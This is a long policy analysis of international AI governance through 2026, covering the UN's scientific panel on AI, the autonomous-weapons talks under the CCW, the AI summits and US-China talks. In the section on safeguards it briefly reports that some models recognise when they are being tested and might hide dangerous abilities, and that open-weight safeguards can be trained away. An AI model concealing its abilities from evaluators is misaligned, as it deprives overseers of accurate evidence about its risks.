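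Much of the rest concerns benefits and everyday harms. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, but the screening worked because clinics could treat those who needed it. In Tigrinya, a language spoken by at least seven million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, a machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The evidence on jobs conflicts. Employment has fallen by roughly 15 percent among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect.

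Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI describes systems that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who build them. The wording matters because governments may copy the definition into law. Elsewhere in the report, however, the panel writes that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", where a reader would find someone to hold responsible.

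### Biological misuse in the report

The panel says little about biological weapons. The summary lists biotechnology, alongside fraud and financial manipulation, among the fields where AI might help malicious novices. A passage on hacking mentions that advanced models might help private actors with biological threats. The most detailed discussion is one entry in a list of evidence gaps. It says that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying engineered agents, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood.

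The second half of that entry is fair, but the first half is too confident, and the panel cites no source for it. Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices in the laboratory, Zhang found a large one in computer-based tasks, and neither study tested deployment. The panel's entry does not mention the difference between the two results.

This is partly a matter of time, and the panel can return to the subject. It may issue a brief whenever it likes, and one on misuse by individuals would fit its mandate. Its examples of possible briefs include the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, but not biology. BWC members will probably not receive a report from their own proposed science body before 2028, so a brief in 2027 would fill a gap.

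### Safeguards, and who can judge them

The report is more useful on safeguards, which matter as much for biological misuse as for other kinds. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain levels of risk, but they set those levels themselves and no outsider verifies them. Government experts mostly see only the test results that companies choose to share. The safety of an AI model depends largely on "developer goodwill", whereas a drug or an aircraft needs an independent assessment.

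Test results are also becoming harder to interpret. Some models recognise when they are being tested and might hide a dangerous ability. Others were trained on data that included the answers. The panel wants tests that change over time, monitoring after release, and deeper access for trusted evaluators.

Protection against misuse depends a good deal on how a company releases a model. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can refuse requests and block users, though the panel calls even this protection "currently insufficient". If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download a copy and train the safeguards away, and the company cannot recall the copies. Open weights also let poorer countries adapt a model to local needs without depending on a foreign supplier, so many governments would resist a ban on them. Safeguards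 also tend to work less well in languages with little training data than in English.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It adds that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the technology and adapt their rules. This second claim is more a judgement than a measurement, since the panel cites only one journal article for it, from 2024. According to a better-known figure from the UN's trade and development body, 118 countries, most of them developing, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

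The panel calls the result an evidence dilemma. Governments that act early have little evidence to go on, while those that wait for firm evidence may miss the chance to prevent harm. A scientific report can shorten the delay, but a ministry without specialists still has to decide how far to trust it. The panel suggests national AI safety institutes and loans of technical staff to regulators.

Suggestions like these come close to the recommendations that the panel is not allowed to make. When a journalist asked at the launch why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise its work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Yet the report calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers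 and governments. Because the UN set up and staffs the panel, it is obviously hard for the panel to judge neutrally whether the UN should host such talks, and the passage lends some support to the United States' complaint.

### The first Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July 2026

The panel presented its report on the first day of the Dialogue. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the meeting. According to the United Nations (2026), governments, companies, civil society and individuals had sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. The programme included speeches by governments, exchanges with other participants, thematic discussions and side events. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* notes that non-governmental participants needed accreditation and that nobody could attend purely as an individual.

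The co-chairs grouped the resolution's seven topics into four themes:

- opportunities and effects, including economic, ethical and cultural ones
- AI divides, meaning unequal skills, access and infrastructure
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with attention to making national approaches compatible
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

Biological misuse would come under the third theme, but it does not appear in the published descriptions. The balance among the themes reflects what governments asked for in the February debate. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for those countries to be included fairly in AI governance. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries to benefit from impartial scientific guidance. The European Union, joined by Australia, Canada, South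 Korea and others, stressed the panel's scientific independence. Danger from the most capable models was one concern among several, and many delegations considered it less pressing than access to AI.

In Geneva, Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, participants emphasised science-based cooperation as a way to deal with problems of trust, fairness and access. Almost any government could accept themes this broad. The resolution did not call for negotiations at the meeting, so the lack of a binding result is not a failure, but governments' ability to agree was not tested either.

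That test is due in New York in May 2027, when the second Dialogue meets. The panel's first full annual report should be ready by then.

### Comparison with the climate panel and the Safety Report

Commentators often call the new panel an "IPCC for AI", as Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) observed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The new panel more closely resembles the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. Thirty countries agreed to support the report at the Bletchley Park summit. An interim version followed in May 2024, and full editions in early 2025 and February 2026.

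| | UN panel on AI | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between main reports | One year | Six to seven years | About one year |
| Choice of experts | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints | Governments and observer organisations nominate, an elected bureau selects | Chair and organisers assemble a team of about 100 |
| Governments' control of the text | None | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line | May comment, but the chair and writers decide |
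| Subject | Benefits and risks of civilian AI | Climate change | Risks of general-purpose AI |

The IPCC's procedure gives governments a reason to accept its findings, because their own delegates have approved every line of the summary. But approval is slow, and Oweke writes that it has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A six-year cycle would be too slow for AI, where a finding can be out of date in six months. Approval also doesn't guarantee that a government will keep supporting the IPCC. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from it.

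In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report and add footnotes. This would have made a government's objection visible without removing the finding. The resolution provides for no such review, so a state that dislikes a finding can only criticise it from outside or try to influence who sits on the panel.

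The panel may still lack independence even though its work is free from line-by-line approval. A Tech Policy Press article argues that the panel's preliminary report does not establish its independence, for two reasons. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not what each gave, and it does not explain how members decide what to write when they disagree. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the panel assesses. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

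The panel could answer charges of donor influence more easily if outsiders could check them, although a tie to a donor does not show that anyone influenced the report's text, and the report is not flattering to AI companies. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, both as candidates and throughout their terms, but the UN does not have to publish the disclosures. BWC delegates had the same argument about their own science body. Canada said then that declarations are routine and not a punishment, and that view applies equally well to the panel.

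The UN's role is another weakness. Oweke says governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone, and wanted UN staff to provide only administrative help. That office still coordinates the secretariat, and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, is the envoy who promoted the UN's role in AI governance from the start. The staff who help with drafting come from the United Nations University and answer to the panel on content, which provides some protection.

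The Safety Report has had more time to settle its procedures, but it depends on Britain, which appointed the chair and provides the secretariat. Its organisers say that neither governments nor companies influenced the content of the first full edition. It covers biology much more thoroughly than the UN panel's report does. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the second edition, describes a report of more than 200 pages and 1,451 references, with a separate section on biological and chemical risks. A BWC delegation with time for only one of the two reports should read that section.

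### Duplication and talk

The American complaint of 2024 about duplication has some force, because the Safety Report already exists. The UN panel cites that report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. The panel justifies its existence by arguing that other assessments are limited to a region or sector, or lack continuity. The continuity argument is weak against the Safety Report, which has appeared every year since 2024.

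The Dialogue also competes with other UN initiatives. On 8 July 2026, the day after it closed, ITU convened the first meeting of a separate AI for Good Global Commission in the same city. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that the chief executive of Salesforce and the president of Rwanda would lead the commission, with members including the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. ITU's AI summit and a UN forum on digital development also took place that week. In a second article, *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke describes the Dialogue as one of a growing number of AI summits and doubts whether they will add up to anything coherent.

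The best reply is that the panel involves a wider range of countries. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* contrasts the panel with a recent G7 meeting at which a few heads of government sat with technology executives. Thirty countries backed the Safety Report, while the whole Assembly created the panel, and members from Burkina Faso, Uganda and Saint Kitts and Nevis helped to write its report. Supporters of the panel, like those of the BWC's proposed Review Group, hope that governments will trust a report more if people from their own region worked on it. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the panel's report changed a government's policy, and five months is too soon to expect that.

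Wide membership does not guarantee that everyone can attend. Chatham House warned that meetings in Geneva and New York could create cost, travel and visa problems for participants from developing countries. The resolution encourages donors to pay for travel but does not require it.

Bengio and Ressa defend having scientists describe the problem and governments decide what to do. At the launch Ressa told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", but the Dialogue's mandate did not allow for that. Only the 2027 consultations on common understandings come close. The resolution does not specify how governments are to agree on these understandings, and the United States, which objects to the whole exercise, could refuse to take part. The other governments could go ahead, but the United States has three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, so without it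 their understandings would have little effect on how companies build the most capable models. They could still be useful on matters that each government controls, such as training regulators or reporting AI accidents.

During the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies. It can decide this by a vote, unlike the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

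## The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

The General Assembly kept military AI out of the work of its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, but governments have discussed one military use of AI in Geneva since 2014. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) meet there to consider rules for lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person deciding on that particular attack. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on the subject. A clear majority had wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, but Russia and the United States opposed one.

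The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework to which its 128 members can add protocols, each on one kind of weapon. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before armies had widely deployed them, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hope to repeat that. But the members last added a protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars.

### From expert meetings to a mandate

In 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 Review Conference then created a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for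 what the weapons do. At the next Review Conference, in 2021, members could not agree to start negotiating, so the group continued its discussions.

In November 2023, the members gave the group the more definite task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Elements are the main contents of an agreement before lawyers draft it. An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so states that disagreed about which they wanted could still work on the same text and postpone that dispute, the main one, to the Review Conference of 2026. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to other governments by the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, calls the mandate a "carefully crafted formula".

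The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years, half as many as the BWC working group had in four years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a rolling text in 2024 and kept revising it, much as Meyer did for the BWC a year later. By December 2025 the text filled a few pages. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the usual warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

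### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating others

The text has two tiers. The first prohibits autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that for some other reason nobody could use lawfully. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon when its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require.

The second tier allows all other autonomous weapons on conditions. In the December 2025 version, states should:

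- have a person assess what the law requires, within a responsible chain of command
- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for instance by learning during use
- make sure that the weapon can be switched off in time "and/or" that it destroys or disables itself
- test it in realistic conditions, train its operators, and guard against their tendency to trust the machine too much

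Most of these conditions begin with "should", while the prohibitions begin with "it is prohibited". The "and/or" would permit a weapon that nobody can recall after launch, as long as it eventually destroys itself.

The prohibitions add little to existing law, which already bans indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, accepted the July 2026 draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two rules that would go further. The first, set out in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC doubts that these weapons could reliably spare wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it expects police forces and criminals would also get the technology.

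The second rule would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it carries troops, but the bus is protected again once they get off. A weapon launched an hour earlier might not detect that change. This problem does not arise with a tank, which remains a military object. Earlier drafts had included a restriction of this kind, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

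The United States and Russia hold that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, so a text that restates existing law is enough for them. In September 2026 the Russian delegation said that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians. That is possible in some cases, since a machine does not panic or seek revenge, but it depends on how well the machine recognises a target. Delegations found it hard to agree on wording on target recognition.

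### How technical questions became questions of wording

Campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" over weapons since 2013. American policy, set out in a 2012 Pentagon directive, instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Control suggests that someone can steer or stop the weapon after launch, whereas a commander can exercise judgement entirely beforehand, by deciding that a weapon suits a mission. The rolling text combined the two phrases as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which each side could interpret in its own way.

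The conditions in the second tier make the phrase somewhat more specific, because engineers can build in limits on area and duration, and lawyers can check them. But the conditions include no figures. An operator who looks at a screen for ten seconds before approving each target has formal control but may exercise very little judgement, and the December text does not settle whether that is enough. Russia wants each state to decide the forms and methods of control for itself.

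Predictability caused a similar problem. A weapon's effects can be hard to predict because nobody knows what it will encounter in the field, even if its software behaves identically in every test. The software itself can also be unpredictable if it learned from examples and then encounters an object unlike any of them. Commanders can reduce the first kind of unpredictability by limiting where and for how long the weapon operates. Reducing the second requires extensive testing, and no test includes every object on a battlefield.

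The December 2025 text dealt mainly with effects. At consultations in January 2026, some participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. One delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems. By July the text included those terms again, along with "explainability", and the ICRC describes the standard as one of "adequately" predictable and reliable functions. "Adequately" sets no error rate, which is reasonable because a system that mistakes one vehicle in a hundred might be acceptable in an empty desert but not in a town. In practice, though, each army would decide what is adequate. When in den Bosch later summarised the adopted report, he mentioned a requirement to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects but did not use the word "predictable".

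Delegations also rewrote the definition of the weapons. Drafts up to June 2026 described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components. The adopted report describes weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In den Bosch told delegations that the new wording meant the same and avoided terms that some of them understood differently.

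Aurel Sari disputes this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without that data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording but might be under the new one. The problem is greater in a network where one sensor finds a target, a second confirms it and any of several launchers fires, because the combination of sensors and launchers can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new definition could oblige a state to review the legality of ordinary sensors as if they were weapons. Sari does not think a wide definition is necessarily a mistake, but doubts that the governments intended this one and expects the question to come up again in any negotiation.

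RSIS's *International regulation of lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026) reports that the United States used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that navigates to its target autonomously, against Iran in February 2026. The same definition excludes this drone if a person chose its target, because navigating to a target is different from selecting it. It also excludes software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, however quickly the officer approves them.

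The 2023 mandate called for legal, military and technological expertise, and outside institutes provided some of it. In June 2026, for example, UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (2026) gave governments a common set of cases to discuss. Scenarios are useful because two delegations can accept the same phrase while picturing different weapons, but they don't help when a delegation understands the difference and prefers the vague phrase.

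In September 2025, Austria's delegate warned that adopting a "low-quality definition" for the sake of consensus could damage the discussions "for decades or even centuries". The United States replied that the group needed, and could achieve, both quality and consensus, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

### The report of 4 September 2026

Support for moving on to negotiations grew quickly in the last year of the mandate. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number passed 70 when a group of African states joined during the March 2026 session. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them. That is 52 percent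 of the membership, which would be enough to win a vote but carries little weight because the CCW decides by consensus.

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. A majority supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States, like Russia, India and Turkey, wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. It formally asked at least six other governments to support its position on the draft, which one diplomat took as a sign that it still wanted some kind of agreement.

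The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to in den Bosch's summary in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the elements cover:

- a definition of lethal autonomous weapons
- the application of the laws of war, with related prohibitions and regulations
- human judgement and control, with measures for exercising them
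- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life
- responsibility and accountability

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse these elements and decide, again by consensus, how work should continue.

In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Austria said that it fell well below expectations, because a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and made fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report understated the progress of earlier sessions, but thought it sufficient to start negotiations. Both judgements can be right. All CCW members, including the main military powers, had accepted a detailed common text on these weapons for the first time, partly because the text did not commit them to anything.

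At the preparatory meeting, states disagreed over the expert group's next mandate. Austria said another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions" and said taking the subject to another body would be counterproductive. China hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Britain praised the CCW as uniquely suited to the work but avoided saying whether it wanted a treaty.

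### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty have also used the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The full Assembly votes in December and normally follows the committee.

| First Committee vote | In favour | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
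| 2025 | 156 | Completion of the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | An advance "to negotiations on an instrument" |

The 2025 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots (2025). In 2026 five countries voted against (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and nine abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold edits a newsletter on the laws of war and favours a treaty.

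The number of states supporting the resolutions has hardly changed since 2023, but the resolutions have become more demanding, and the United States has switched from voting for them to voting against them. The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution referred to an "instrument", which might be voluntary, and left the negotiating to the CCW, where any opponent could still block it. India and Turkey prefer guidelines, yet neither voted against the resolution. More than twice as many states voted for it as had said they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text.

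Other resolutions deal with military AI more generally, including intelligence analysis, logistics and software that recommends targets. The Assembly adopted the first, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, in December 2024. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second, in 2025, arranged informal exchanges among states in Geneva during 2026. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) warns that governments may be missing a chance to align the two sets of talks. The separation is a practical problem because software that recommends targets can shape an attack as much as an autonomous weapon does, and only the newer, less developed talks cover it.

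### The Review Conference, 16–21 November 2026

Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons at the Review Conference, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries from different regions had already proposed 25 days and a deadline in 2027.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority nevertheless supported a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. Løvold's account of the following days, Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, shows how the mandate shrank in closed meetings:

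| Stage | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, October | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
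| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. On Friday night the majority proposed several more compromises, including "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia then objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the others removed them.

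*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) and *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) also report that the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

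Read strictly, the new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate. The group previously had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it has to produce the instrument. In UN practice, a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can lead to a treaty. In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. But that committee's task was always to write a convention, and it could vote when consensus failed. The CCW group can finish its work with a voluntary code, and any member can prevent it from finishing.

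### Whether to leave the consensus forum

The day the conference ended, the Future of Life Institute said in a statement, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), that "we must take the issue elsewhere". Løvold also thinks that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to do so outside the CCW.

Advocates of negotiating a ban on autonomous weapons outside the CCW usually cite the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines as a precedent. In May 1996 CCW members tightened their protocol on mines but could not agree to ban them. That October Canada invited governments to write a ban outside the CCW and return to Ottawa to sign it by the end of 1997. The states that took part finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 of them signed it in December. More than 160 states eventually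 joined. They destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal exports almost ceased. The United States never joined but hardly used such mines for three decades. Advocates expect a ban on autonomous weapons to stigmatize them similarly and so influence even governments that refuse to sign.

Leaving the CCW would have other advantages. About a third of UN members do not belong to it and could take part in talks elsewhere. Negotiators could add the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people and restore the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, since they would no longer need Russian or American approval. They could also work to a deadline.

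The counterargument is that a treaty without the main military powers would bind few of the countries that matter. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the landmine treaty, and Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. The stigma against mines lasted while most members felt safe, but it weakened once some of them faced an enemy that ignored it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the treaty. The United States had begun sending mines to Ukraine a few months earlier.

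Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than landmines. By the 1990s many officers considered mines old-fashioned and of limited use, whereas armies now regard autonomy as a way to keep drones working when an enemy jams their radio links. Anyone can recognise a mine, but a software update may allow a drone that needed an operator's approval to attack without it. Outsiders would often be unable to tell whether a state had broken the ban, which would weaken the stigma of breaking it.

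These points are reasons not to expect too much from a separate treaty, but they do not show that staying in the CCW would achieve more. Russia and the United States can decline to be bound either way. In the CCW they can also block what other members want to agree to, which is how the September report lost paragraphs that most members wanted. A separate treaty would at least bind the states that joined it, some of which buy or build armed drones. It would also give their officers a clearer rule than "context-appropriate". Its members could keep attending the CCW, as the supporters of the landmine ban did.

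The General Assembly could open such negotiations by a majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty on nuclear weapons. But many of the 163 countries that voted for the October resolution are US allies, and they would have to decide whether to write rules for weapons they expect to use alongside American forces.

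## AI summits and the US–China channel

Governments have also discussed AI outside the UN, at a series of summits that began in 2023. No single state can block a text at these summits. In 2026 the United States and China resumed direct talks about AI risks, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents.

### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

Britain called the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, because of fears about the most capable AI models. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed its declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields of special concern. On the second day, the EU and ten countries, not including China, agreed with leading companies that governments would help test new models before release.

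The Seoul summit of May 2024 went furthest on biology. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. They promised to work on thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous without extra safeguards, in time for the next summit. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, separately promised to publish their own thresholds and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below them.

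The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no common thresholds. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement was vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

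At Delhi in February 2026, nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration. Most of its seven themes were about access to AI, skills and economic growth. The American delegation endorsed it even though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The new promises companies made there were about sharing statistics on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

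| Summit | Who supported the main text | Who stayed out | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Nobody who was invited; Britain did not invite Russia | Biotechnology named as a special concern |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Help with biological weapons named as a severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, Britain | Not mentioned |
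| Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | None of the leading AI powers | Not one of the seven themes |

The names of the meetings changed in the same direction, from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in Delhi. Politics explains more of this change than new evidence does. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and France wanted to attract investment. The laboratory trial that found no clear benefit to novices did not begin until four months after Paris.

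The later summits also included many more developing countries, which had other worries. dig.watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), a record of one session in Delhi, quotes the Indian computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran as saying of accounts of AI's social effects that "all of these stories are coming to us from the west". Ravindran wanted research on what AI was doing to children and communities in India. A government can reasonably care more about those effects than about a pandemic that may never happen, but a summit that tries to reflect every government's priorities can give little time to any one danger.

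The Seoul promises still had some effect after governments had turned to other priorities. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published safety frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, and such frameworks usually cover biological weapons. However, each company chose its own thresholds, and the governments that had promised to work on common ones never produced them.

Switzerland is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, the year of the BWC's Review Conference. The Swiss could put biological misuse back on the agenda, and many diplomats who know the subject already work in the city.

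### The network of testing institutes

The summits' most durable product is a group of government institutes that test AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the time of the Bletchley Park meeting. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect such institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

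The network works mainly on testing methods. Two institutes can reach different conclusions about a model's safety if they phrase the same questions differently or allow the model a different number of attempts. Members have therefore run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. The exercises in 2024 and 2025 covered general knowledge, performance in different languages, and agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. None tested whether models could help with biological weapons. Detailed questions on that subject are sensitive, so institutes with such tests have good reason to share them with only a few partners.

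While the summits were dropping biology, the two leading institutes gave it more prominence. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. In June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with biosecurity among its priorities. Both governments had refused to sign the Paris statement but kept working on the risk. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

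The network has no power over companies, and few of its members could examine a leading model thoroughly without the developer's help. China is not a member. Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025, but the two have no joint testing programme. A safety test that both Washington and Beijing accepted would have to come from elsewhere, possibly from their new dialogue.

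### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI risks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, which ended without a joint statement. That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting planned for September as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

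Chinese and US teams discussed AI just before Xi's state visit to Washington, as part of the trade negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American team. After the visit, which ended on 25 September, each government published an account of what the presidents had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. Under both, the two countries would hold a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November, and establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

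The American and Chinese texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who took the American wording literally might decide that an accident with an ordinary model did not need reporting. The difference may also be only a matter of taste.

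Over the following weeks, each government explained its aims separately. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep people in charge.

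In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* set out a Chinese view of the agenda. The article was published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, since they could not coordinate without common definitions. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. It also called for more countries to have a voice. These proposals are more demanding than anything in Bessent's speech, but they came from a commentator with access to Chinese negotiators, not from the Chinese government.

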